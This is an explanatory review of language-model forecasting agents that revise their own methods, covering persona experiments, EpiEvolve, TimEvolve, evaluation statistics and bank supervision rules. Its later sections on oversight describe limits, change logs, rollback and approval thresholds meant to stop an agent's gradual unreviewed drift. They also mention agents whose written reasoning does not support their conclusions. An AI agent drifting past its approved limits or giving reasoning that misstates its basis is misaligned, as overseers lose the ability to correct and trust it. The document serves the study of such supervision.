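To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović gave two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, the same data and varied only the persona they imitated. One persona was an economist active since the early 1970s, another had started work in the mid-2000s, and a neutral one had no professional history. Each model made five forecasts per persona with each of four data vintages, for a total of 120 forecasts.

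With the January 2021 vintage, the average forecast for the year was 3.87% for the experienced persona and 2.42% for the young one. With the April vintage, the forecasts were 5.33% and 3.63%, and with the October vintage they were 6.08% and 5.70%. The neutral persona's forecast was between the two each time.

Both models' training data included the outcome, so the forecasts themselves can't show how well either model would have done in 2021. Stevanović's solution is to look only at the gap between personas. If leakage shifts every persona's forecast by the same amount λ, then

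(experienced + λ) − (young + λ) = experienced − young

and the leakage cancels, however large it is. This depends entirely on λ being the same. The experienced persona's prompt mentions the oil embargo and the inflation of the 1970s, which also appear in many articles written after 2021 to explain the surge. If those words make the model draw more on such articles, λ is larger for the experienced persona, and the gap includes the difference.

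Stevanović argues against leakage partly because the gap narrowed from 1.70 points in April to 0.38 in October, and leakage from a fixed set of training texts should not fade. But most of the narrowing occurred because nine of the twelve months were known by October, and so were identical for both personas. For the remaining three months, the experienced persona forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one forecast 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The average gap for those months was 1.5 points, about the same as in January. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence against leakage, and also weak evidence that the young persona learned faster from the new data.

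Part of the gap comes from the wording of the prompts. The young persona's prompt includes the statement that its view of inflation is anchored to the low and stable rates of the previous two decades, so a low forecast partly reflects that instruction. Still, the experiment shows that a short description of someone's past can move a language model's inflation forecast by about 1.5 points while the data stay the same. An analyst who uses such a model would have to choose that description without knowing which past the coming year will resemble.

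## How do agents that revise their own methods work, and do they forecast better?

An adaptive agent repeats a routine that careful analysts already follow after a bad forecast:

1. Record each forecast before the outcome comes out, with the data and reasoning behind it.
2. Score the forecast when the official figure arrives.
3. Look for a pattern in the errors and a likely cause.
4. Propose a change of method.
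5. Test the change, usually by replaying recent months with and without it.
6. Adopt the change if it helps, and otherwise keep the old method.

In the earlier example of an autoregression after a rise in mean inflation, the agent would find in its log that the forecasts were too low by about the same amount whatever the inputs, which suggests that the mean has moved. The agent might propose correcting the intercept, refitting the model on the last two years, or including energy prices. It would forecast recent months again with each change and adopt the one that reduced the error most.

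An ordinary program could do all this if its author listed the possible diagnoses and changes in advance. The reason to use a language model is that it might handle causes nobody listed.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, and Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*, describe their agents with very similar equations. In simplified form,

forecast(t) = f(x(t), S(t))

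S(t+1) = U(S(t), forecasts and outcomes known by t)

S contains everything the agent may revise, and U is the rule for revising it. In a fixed model, S never changes. When forecasting a year ahead, the agent has to wait a year for each outcome, however good U is.

### What the agent can change

The simplest revision is to change which data the agent uses. An agent that missed a jump in petrol prices could start checking them every week. It can also store a lesson, which is a sentence or rule that it adds to its prompt in similar circumstances. A lesson takes effect immediately, and a person can read or delete it, but the language model may misapply it. An agent with several forecasting models can shift weight between them, as the fixed-share rule does. If none of them suits the new regime, it can rewrite their code. Some agents retrain the language model. This can change how the model interprets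 any kind of evidence, but it requires many scored forecasts, and what the model has learned is hard to inspect.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to the software it writes. It counts an agent as self-evolving only if updates to the agent improve its later work, compared with the version before the update under similar conditions. The natural baseline for a forecasting agent is therefore the same agent with its updates switched off. That comparison shows whether revision helps, but a simpler statistical method might still forecast better than both versions.

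### What reading could add

Statistical methods adjust a forecast only after a change appears in the data, but governments often announce changes in advance. In June 2020, Germany announced that it would cut its main rate of value-added tax from 19% to 16% on 1 July and restore it on 1 January. If shops passed the cut on in full, prices of the affected goods would fall by 2.5% and later rise again. A model using only past inflation could not take account of the fall until the July figures came out, and would have no basis for predicting the rise in January. An agent that had read the announcement could have adjusted its forecasts for both months in June. Economists at central banks make such adjustments by hand.

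Reading news reports could also help an agent identify the kind of shock, which weights based on oil prices alone can't do. The agent could label each past episode by cause and give more weight to those with the same cause as today's. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system called CALM, which looks for anomalies in streams of data. A language model judges whether unusual data are passing noise or a lasting shift, and CALM retrains its forecasting model only on the lasting shifts. CALM faces the earlier problem of telling an outlier from a break, but it relies on the language model's judgement, which could be wrong, instead of waiting for another observation.

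The agent could also search for a similar period in the past. In 2021 it would have had to choose between the 1970s and 1946–48, and experts disagreed about which was the better parallel. The persona experiment showed that a language model's choice may depend heavily on its prompt.

### EpiEvolve: learning from each variant

The most detailed test of an adaptive agent across regime changes comes from epidemic forecasting. Lu and colleagues built EpiEvolve to forecast the trend in COVID-19 hospitalisations in each US state, on a five-step scale from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. They fine-tuned a fairly small language model, Qwen3-14B, on data up to the end of May 2021 and then froze its parameters. In a replay of the 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022, EpiEvolve made 50 forecasts a week and saw the outcomes only after fixing all 50. New variants repeatedly changed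 the relationship between the inputs and hospitalisations, which is a concept shift.

When a week's outcomes arrive, the language model writes one sentence about each forecast, saying which evidence supported it and which should have changed it. EpiEvolve stores this sentence with the forecast, the outcome and the conditions at the time. For each new forecast, it retrieves the eight most relevant past cases, halving the similarity score of any case from another regime. It also turns recurring lessons into rules and tracks how often each rule has been right. It declares a new regime if its average error rises more than two standard deviations above the training level, or if public surveillance data show a new dominant variant. The replay had seven such alarms, four triggered by a new dominant variant and three by rising error.

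Lu and colleagues give the example of Florida in mid-June 2022, when the BA.5 variant was spreading. Hospitalisations had been stable in four of the previous five weeks, and without its memory the model forecast another stable week. The memory contained a case from Florida in December 2021, when the arrival of BA.1 had ended a stable period, and one from neighbouring Georgia a week earlier. It also held a rule linking new variants to moderate increases under similar conditions, which had been right in 10 of 14 weeks. With this information the model correctly forecast a moderate increase, and the rule's record became 11 out of 15.

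The table compares versions of the system. BA.5 and BQ.1 were the last two variants, and the hardest to forecast.

| Version | Accuracy, all weeks | Accuracy, BA.5 | Accuracy, BQ.1 | Weeks to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 56.1% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 5 |
| Model with repeated fine-tuning | 56.6% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 5 |
| Fixed model and past cases | 59.1% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 4 |
| Fixed model, past cases and lessons | 60.4% | 52.3% | 54.1% | 3 |
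| Full EpiEvolve, with rules | 62.9% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 2 |

The gain over the fixed model was about 4 percentage points under the first three variants and 13 under the last two, so the memory helped most when the old relations had broken down. Removing the alarm for new regimes lowered accuracy to 61.2% and delayed recovery by a week. Lu and colleagues measure "weeks to recover" against each version's own later accuracy in the new regime, so under BA.5 the fixed model counted as recovered at a much lower accuracy.

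The comparison with outside forecasters is less convincing. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from about forty teams, scored 32.5% overall and 13.9% under BA.5. Random guessing among the five classes would score 20%. Lu and colleagues converted the Hub's forecasts of patient numbers into classes, which may explain much of its poor score. In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues found no study in which a language-model system beat specialised models, including the Hub's, on the main epidemic targets.

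Leakage is also possible, because Qwen3 was released in 2025 and its training text probably covers the whole test period. All five versions in the table use the same model, so leakage is unlikely to explain the gaps between them unless the stored cases help the model recall what happened next.

### What carries over to economics

The general design would work with economic data. An agent could store its inflation forecasts by country or by category of goods, retrieve cases from similar conditions, and keep a record for each rule. It could do this with a commercial language model that its users can't retrain.

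But EpiEvolve had unusually good feedback, with 50 outcomes every week. A forecaster of US inflation gets one a month and would need more than four years to collect 50. Forecasting 50 countries or price categories at once would help less than the number of outcomes suggests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the agent learns about as much about its average error from 50 simultaneous outcomes as from two independent ones. Correlated errors also limit what an agent can learn from 50 states in an epidemic, but a new batch of outcomes arrives each week.

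Variants also have names, and laboratories track how common each one is. Economic regimes have no comparable real-time labels. The NBER announces recessions only months after they begin, and no official body announces shifts in the Phillips curve. An agent that forecasts the economy would therefore have to rely more on its own errors to detect a change. In EpiEvolve, the agent's errors triggered only three of the seven alarms.

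### Editing a statistical forecast

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, gave the language-model agent a narrower task. Google's pretrained model TimesFM first forecasts daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. The agent can then multiply the forecast by a factor over a range of dates or replace the values for particular days, and it must give evidence for each edit. It can't alter past data or the original forecast. When sales figures arrive, the agent compares them with the original and edited forecasts. If an edit increased the error, the agent writes a one-sentence lesson for similar events.

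The edits helped a great deal over the nine-day Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. The agent's average miss was 102 tickets (on a rescaled count), compared with 857 for TimesFM alone and 507 for Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had been given the holiday dates. The agent found the matching days of the lunar calendar in 2025 and used their sales as its forecast. A simple rule could have done the same without a language model, but Liao and colleagues didn't test one. Over 126 days that included four holidays, the agent's average miss was 186, compared with 183 for Prophet.

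They tested the memory separately over three ordinary weeks in January 2026. In the second week, the agent's average miss was 176 with its memory and 172 without it. In the third, it was 60 with the memory and 93 without. The memory had recorded that sales exceeded the TimesFM forecast by 2.5% in the first week and 18.1% in the second. The first record was little help in the second week, when the gap suddenly grew, but the two records together pointed to a large upward correction for the third. An ordinary intercept correction would have made much the same adjustment. The comparison covers only one route and two weeks, so the result could also be luck.

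### Changing the weight of each model

Hu and colleagues' agent, TimEvolve, is the closest of these systems to the combination methods described earlier. It starts with forecasts from several pretrained and statistical models, and weights each partly by its past accuracy. A language model reads dated reports and search results and proposes alternatives, each of which uses some of the models and may add a correction. A small regression chooses one alternative, and a second decides how far to move towards it from the weighted average. If b is the weighted average, a the chosen alternative and α a number between 0 and 1,

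forecast = b + α·(a − b)

Suppose b is 3% inflation, a is 4% and actual inflation is 3.4%. The best α would have been 0.4. If inflation had been 2.8%, the best α would have been 0, because the alternative would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The agent records these values and learns when the language model's proposals deserve more weight. This addresses a weakness of Liao and colleagues' agent, which relies only on written lessons to judge how far to trust an edit.

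Hu and colleagues tested TimEvolve on series from eight fields, including a monthly economic series that it forecast 6 to 12 months ahead. Errors are in standardised units.

| Version of TimEvolve | Mean squared error, economic series |
|---|---|
| No updates | 0.220 |
| All updates except the models' weights | 0.205 |
| All updates except the choice of alternative | 0.196 |
| All updates except α | 0.190 |
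| All updates | 0.181 |

Updating cut the mean squared error by 18%, or the RMSE by about 9%. This was the largest of the eight improvements in mean squared error, which averaged 6.3%. Without updates, TimEvolve did worse than Moirai-Large, a single pretrained model that scored 0.198. With updates, it was slightly ahead of the best rival agent, at 0.186. The comparison doesn't include an autoregression or a no-change forecast, benchmarks that have beaten more complex models elsewhere.

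The gain is also weak evidence that the language model helps. Reweighting models by their past errors mattered most, and forecasters did that long before language models existed. Hu and colleagues froze each kind of update in turn, but never tested a version that removed only the language model.

Before each outcome, TimEvolve stores the forecasts of all its models and alternatives, including those it didn't use, so it can score all of them once the outcome is known. This looks especially useful for economics, where a forecaster may get only twelve outcomes a year. When TimEvolve learned only from the models and alternative it had chosen, its error on the economic series rose from 0.181 to 0.208. The method assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, which may not be true of a central bank's forecasts.

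### Agents that rewrite code or retrain themselves

*AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) shows economists how to build agents that fetch data and write and debug econometric code. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that turns a researcher's hunch into an experiment on a simulated economy of households, firms, a government and a bank. An agent could use such a simulation to check whether a suspected shock would produce the errors it has seen. The AgentEconomist paper evaluates the quality of the research ideas but does not evaluate forecasts.

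SEA-TS, one of the systems in Xu and colleagues' survey, rewrites forecasting programs by generating many versions of an algorithm, measuring their errors on held-out data and building on the best ones. The result is ordinary code that people can inspect and run without further calls to a language model. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated searches against the same held-out data can overfit to that data. For example, suppose 200 new versions are exactly as accurate as the old one, but chance moves each measured error up or down by about 5%. If these differences are independent, the best version will typically appear about 14% better than the old one.

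*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes EvoForesight, which updates a language model's parameters as well as its stored skills. One part of the system uses the news to write questions about future events, a second forecasts the answers, and a third learns from the outcomes. The system also analyses the forecaster's failures so that later questions target its weak points. Writing questions about all kinds of events provides far more feedback than economic statistics alone, but a model that learns to forecast elections or product launches won't necessarily get better at forecasting inflation.

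Some evidence suggests that training on real outcomes can work. Xu and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that, after such training, matched larger frontier models in accuracy and gave more reliable probabilities. They also explain why learning from single outcomes is difficult. If an agent gives a recession a 30% chance and one occurs, the forecast may still have been right, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Rewarding a model based only on what happened can teach it to justify that outcome instead of estimating the odds.

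### Trading agents

Markets provide much faster feedback than official statistics, which makes them attractive for adaptive agents. *EvolveTrade* (2026) presents an agent that refines its trading policy from experience. The paper also cites ATLAS, which coordinates several agents and adjusts its prompts as it trades.

The evidence on trading agents is mixed, and most of it doesn't isolate the effect of agents revising their own methods. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents consistently beat buying and holding in live markets, and that the agent's design mattered more than the choice of language model. Xu and colleagues describe less favourable results from PolyBench, a test in which many systems lost money in simulated trading on historical prediction-market prices.

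Profits are also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose an agent beats buy-and-hold by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gap would take 16 years to reach two standard errors. An agent can also earn more by taking more risk in a rising market, so a high return doesn't show that its forecasts were good.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents, far more than most such tests. The agents all ran on the same language model and traded 12 small cryptocurrencies with their users' own money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The study's main variables are the users' settings, the prompts and the handling of orders. Three weeks in such a market can show how agents behave, but little about how they would cope with a change in monetary policy or inflation.

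### Does the language model help?

The strongest negative evidence in Xu and colleagues' survey comes from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who removed or replaced the language model in several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Smaller models trained from scratch could also do better with less computing power. In a larger 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues found that language models did help, and attributed the earlier result to the small scale of the tests. The disagreement is unresolved because the two studies used different procedures.

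Tan and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against agents than it may seem, because the language model in the systems they tested mainly processed numbers, and the standard benchmarks for such systems contain little text that could improve a forecast. An agent that reads about a tax cut before it takes effect has information that is not in the numbers. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* reports that agents are becoming competitive on recent leaderboards by coordinating strong forecasting models, which do the numerical work.

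But a system may not use the text it is given. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which meaningless filler improved forecasts as much as relevant text did, so the gain couldn't have come from the text's content. They also report that retrieving similar past cases works less well after a regime shift, when an agent would need it most. EpiEvolve tries to counter this by giving less weight to cases from other regimes, and removing that discount lowered its accuracy from 62.9% to 60.4%.

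So far, the evidence that revision improves forecasts is clearer than the evidence that language models revise better than ordinary programs. EpiEvolve and TimEvolve each beat a version of themselves without updates, and Liao and colleagues' agent did so in one of two weeks. A fair test of the language model would compare each agent with an ordinary program that has the same forecasts, outcomes and freedom to adjust. It would also include periods when useful news came before the data.

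### No test in a real macroeconomic regime change

None of the systems reviewed has forecast live through a real macroeconomic regime change while revising its own methods. The agents in the live nowcasting test read current news but had no procedure for revising their methods. TimEvolve's economic test was a backtest, and its published errors are averages that don't separate out the months around a regime change. Shi's households adapted to a new inflation policy, but in a simulated economy. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet compared how well stored memories and other forms of continual adjustment handle abrupt regime shifts.

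The 2021 inflation surge suggests one way such an agent could fail. If it had started work in 2010, its memory by December 2020 would have held eleven years of cases in which core inflation stayed low, including some in which oil prices rose or supply chains came under strain. A rule that predicted high inflation from those signs would have had a poor record, and the agent would probably have dropped it. Its experience would have resembled that of the young economist in Stevanović's experiment.

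Such an agent might still have adjusted faster than a fixed model once high figures began arriving in the spring of 2021, as EpiEvolve did after new variants emerged. A replay with a current language model couldn't settle the question, because the model's training data may already include what happened (leakage).

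## How should an agent that changes its own methods be tested and supervised?

An agent that revises its own methods needs a rule for deciding which revisions to keep. Suppose it tries each one on past data and keeps it if chance alone would produce such a large improvement only 5% of the time. If the agent tries 100 worthless revisions, it will keep about five. If the tests are independent, the probability that it keeps at least one is

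1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

In practice many revisions are similar, so they tend to pass or fail together. This lowers the 99.4%, but the expected number of worthless revisions that pass is still five.

Now suppose ten of the 100 revisions are real improvements and the test detects half of them. The agent keeps five good revisions and about 4.5 useless ones (5% of 90), so nearly half of what it adopts is useless. Useless revisions also do some harm, because each extra input or parameter adds estimation error. Human researchers have the same problem, but they try fewer ideas. Korinek shows economists how to build agents in minutes that write their own econometric code, and such an agent can easily try hundreds of ideas.

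### Reducing false discoveries

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of revisions the agent can try. If it tries five worthless revisions instead of 100, the chance that it keeps at least one falls to 23%. The limit has to count every revision the agent tries, including those it discards without reporting.

An evaluator can also hold back some data. The agent can try any number of revisions on the rest, then submits one, which the evaluator scores on the held-back data. A worthless revision then has a 5% chance of passing, however many others the agent tried. But this protection weakens if the agent learns that its revision failed and submits another. After 20 rounds, the chance that at least one worthless revision has passed is up to 64%.

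Another option is a stricter test, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of trials. With 100 revisions, each needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%, but it also rejects many real improvements. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule that limits the average share of accepted changes that are false. To keep that share at 10% with 100 revisions, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002 and so on, and accepts every revision up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0025 and the rest are far larger, this rule accepts three revisions and Bonferroni accepts one. The 10% guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

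Both corrections assume that the evaluator knows the number of trials in advance, whereas an agent may go on proposing changes for years. One solution is to test the k-th revision at

5% / (k·(k+1))

These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the agent runs. The first revision must pass its test at the 2.5% level, the tenth at 0.045% and the hundredth at about 0.0005%. The calculation is valid only if each test uses outcomes that did not influence the design of the revision, and a monthly series provides twelve new outcomes a year.

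That shortage makes strict tests slow in economics. Suppose a revision reduces the squared error, but the monthly difference in squared error between the old and new methods has a standard deviation five times its average. A one-sided 5% test needs about 155 independent months, or 13 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 trials, it needs about 427 months, or 36 years. An agent that required this much evidence would hardly ever adapt to a new regime, so its supervisors have to accept some false discoveries and make the resulting revisions easy to undo.

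The evaluator can run a frozen copy of the original agent alongside the revised one to check whether the revisions help as a whole, as the tests of EpiEvolve and TimEvolve did. This separates the effect of the revisions from changes in the economy. Suppose the revised agent's squared error falls by 30% over two years, while the frozen copy's falls by 35% because the economy became calmer. The revisions then made the squared error about 8% higher than it would have been without them, even though it fell over the period.

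The frozen copy should keep refitting its parameters if the original did, or the agent will get credit for gains that come from ordinary refitting. The copy can also be hard to keep frozen. If a vendor replaces the language model behind both versions, the copy changes too. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group on AI in finance discuss how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

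### A fair test

Running a frozen copy in real time may take ten years to reach a regime change, but a replay of past data can cover several in a few days. For an agent that forecasts US inflation and unemployment, the replays could include the 1973 oil shock, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2021 inflation surge. At each date, the agent should receive only the data vintage and news that existed then.

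The test also needs long calm periods, such as most of the 2010s, and false breaks, in which warning signs appeared but the expected change did not follow. The oil price rise of summer 2008 and the yield-curve inversion of 2022 are good candidates for false breaks.

If the agent replays 2021 first and stores a lesson about supply shocks in its memory, that lesson will leak into its replay of 1973. The evaluator should therefore run the replays in date order or clear the agent's memory between them.

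Historical data contain few breaks, and statisticians disagree about when some of them happened. An evaluator can add artificial ones by copying a calm stretch of data and raising inflation by two percentage points, from a random month onwards in some copies and for only one month in others. The evaluator then knows exactly when each change began and whether it lasted. Because no news reports accompany an artificial break, it tests how the agent handles numbers but not how well it reads the news.

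| Measure | How to calculate it | Misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Months from the break to the alarm, including publication lags | Leaving out breaks that the agent missed |
| False alarms | Alarms per ten years of calm, and alarms after false breaks | Testing only periods that contain a real break |
| Accuracy after the change | Error over the next 24 months, relative to the frozen copy | Comparing the agent with its own later accuracy |
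| Accuracy lost in calm times | Error when nothing changed, relative to the frozen copy | Reporting one average for all months |

The four results are worth reporting separately because some kinds of mistake matter more to some users than to others. Small losses in calm times matter because they add up over many months. Suppose the regime changes once every ten years, and the agent lowers the average squared error by 0.4 for the 24 months after each change, a total reduction of 9.6. If it also raises the error by 0.1 in the other 96 months, that adds 9.6 back, and the revisions produce no net improvement.

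A good score on a few replays is weak evidence. An agent that raises no false alarm in ten independent calm stretches could still have a 26% chance of raising one in the next (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The evaluator should also publish the agent's prompts, tools and running costs. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe how the agent was set up. None of the eight papers on agents reported running costs.

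### What the replay can't show

As in the earlier backtests, using data vintages can't remove what the language model learned about the outcomes in training, a problem Xu and colleagues call parametric leakage. The agent's detection delay in a replay of 2021 therefore means very little, and its revisions are suspect too. It might propose adding shipping costs to an inflation model in December 2020 because its training data included later explanations of what went wrong.

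The frozen copy removes only part of this problem, because the revised agent has more chances to use its knowledge of history to change its methods. A replay can still show whether the agent overfits, follows its limits and restores an old version correctly. The model can't have read about artificial breaks, so they give cleaner evidence on delays. Only a live test gives clean evidence on how an agent combines news and data in a new regime. The agent can run for a year or more without influencing any decision while the evaluator stores its forecasts, though that period may be calm.

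### How bank rules treat a model that changes

Banks already have to manage models that stop working. In the United States, the main guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text.

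Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, then monitors it and compares its output with real outcomes. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. If performance deteriorates, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. How often the bank validates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before fully validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. That exception would suit a new regime, when the old model is failing and the data for a proper test don't exist yet.

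However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing fast. On a plain reading, it covers a regression that forecasts loan losses but not a language-model agent that rewrites that regression. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such agents. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it.

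The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which adds no new requirements for banks. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts can change its behaviour. Examiners may sort uses of AI into four risk tiers, based partly on how much the system does on its own and whether its actions can be reversed. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a bank may define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms. Examiners may then treat any other action as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

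The British rules deal more directly with models that recalibrate themselves. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could include some language-model systems. It also warns that a model may become unsuitable if past relationships between variables no longer hold (concept shift).

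KPMG (2023) explains that the regulator expects banks to assess the sum of a model's automatic recalibrations over a long enough period. The earlier autoregression, with an intercept of 0.4 and a persistence of 0.8, shows why the sum matters. If an agent raises the persistence by 0.01 a month, no single change looks worth reviewing. After a year, the persistence is 0.92 and the model's long-run inflation rate has risen from 2% to 5%.

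These rules apply to banks, not to central banks' own forecasts or to independent forecasters. Still, anyone who runs an agent that changes its own methods could adopt the same practices.

### Approving each change

Human approval can stop a bad revision before it does harm, but it also delays good ones. Suppose half of the proposed revisions are good and half are harmful. A good one lowers the squared error by g a month, while a harmful one raises it by h for the L months until someone notices. If a review takes r months, catches a share c of the harmful revisions and never rejects a good one, it is worthwhile when

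r·g < c·h·L

After the earlier rise in mean inflation from 2% to 6%, correcting the old autoregression would lower its squared error by up to 0.64 a month. A review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.9 months, assuming that h is 0.2, reviewers catch half of the harmful revisions, and the rest last a year. If monitoring finds harmful revisions within three months, the limit drops to two weeks. Quick detection and rollback therefore reduce the need for approval in advance.

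For a monthly inflation forecast, delay needn't be a serious problem, since a review that ends before the next forecast doesn't hold it up. The larger difficulty is the reviewers' workload. A reviewer who receives 100 proposals a week will probably start approving them without much thought. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that cautious risk teams may delay the use of AI, partly because they lack expertise. Several doubted that traditional validation could continue in its current form as agents spread, and preferred more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

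Some regulators also doubt that a person should check every step. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think it more important that someone remains accountable overall. For now, most agents in British finance support decisions that people make and carry out. In a survey described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly for this purpose.

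### Limits, logs and rollback

A compromise is to let the agent make small changes alone and send larger ones to a person. The agent might adjust the weights of approved models, vary the estimation window between five and fifteen years, or correct a forecast by up to one point. A person would have to approve new data sources, rewritten code and retraining. The limits should also apply to the total difference between the current version and the last one a person reviewed, to prevent the slow drift in the persistence example.

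Fixed limits are most likely to block necessary corrections when the economy changes most. A one-point cap would have allowed the 0.8-point correction that the autoregression needed. But Stevanović's standard model underestimated 2021 inflation by 3.4 points, so the cap would have left most of that error uncorrected. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore alert a person at once and widen its published range in the meantime.

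To allow later review, a change log should record the data vintage, the exact version of the model and prompt, every revision the agent tried, the test results and who approved the change. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. The log should also contain the code and data needed to repeat the test, because the agent's own explanation is useful but not sufficient. Xu and colleagues warn that agents can reach conclusions that their written reasoning doesn't support, and that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

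Rollback restores an earlier version if a change turns out badly. This is easy for a prompt or a set of weights, but a retrained model needs a saved copy of its old parameters. The agent's memory may also contain lessons it drew from the faulty version. And rollback can't undo a loan or an interest-rate decision based on a bad forecast.

The decision to roll back also needs a statistical rule. In the earlier example, where the monthly difference in squared error has a standard deviation five times its average, a good revision looks worse than the old method in about 42% of months. An agent that rolled back after one bad month would soon discard most of its improvements. A CUSUM of the difference between the revised agent and the frozen copy would be more reliable, though slower. After a real regime change, the older version may be worse than the faulty revision, so the agent should also have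 a simple benchmark forecast, such as the latest figure, as a fallback.

US regulators have started asking banks how they limit agents, approve and audit the agents' actions, and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### Should AI replace policy economists?

In October 2026, a dispute among former White House economists raised the question of who would supervise such agents. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, said that if he ran it today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" use AI systems instead of hiring 20 economists. Mint's *AI advising the White House?* reports that he later called for a "skeleton staff" working intensively with AI. According to the Swedish report *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan*, published by Realtid, he thinks about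 ten people could do much of the work of his former staff of 35. He bases his argument on what current systems can already do, and built a website with data dashboards, briefings and research papers to illustrate it.

In *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, said that the council's work depends on knowing what a president needs from a particular figure on a particular day. He doubts AI will ever be good at that. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's junior staff went on to senior posts, which no model can do. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it empowering that a senior person can now work without depending on anyone, but she fears a future in which too few young experts replace the old ones and AI supplies the ideas.

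Casey Mulligan, who served on the council's staff in President Trump's first term, questioned the assumption that better tools mean fewer jobs. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists, because faster and better research increased demand for it.

In the objection most relevant to self-revising agents, a former CEA staff member argues in Mint that people rarely learn from an AI model that an idea is bad, while junior economists often notice when something doesn't add up because they haven't yet absorbed all of the profession's assumptions. Those assumptions may be wrong during a regime change. But employing economists doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice, since almost all professional forecasters missed the 2021 surge.

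Both sides argued mainly from experience, but the claim about bad ideas is testable. An evaluator could give AI systems and junior economists the same proposals, some with serious flaws, and count how many flaws each group finds and how often it objects to sound proposals.
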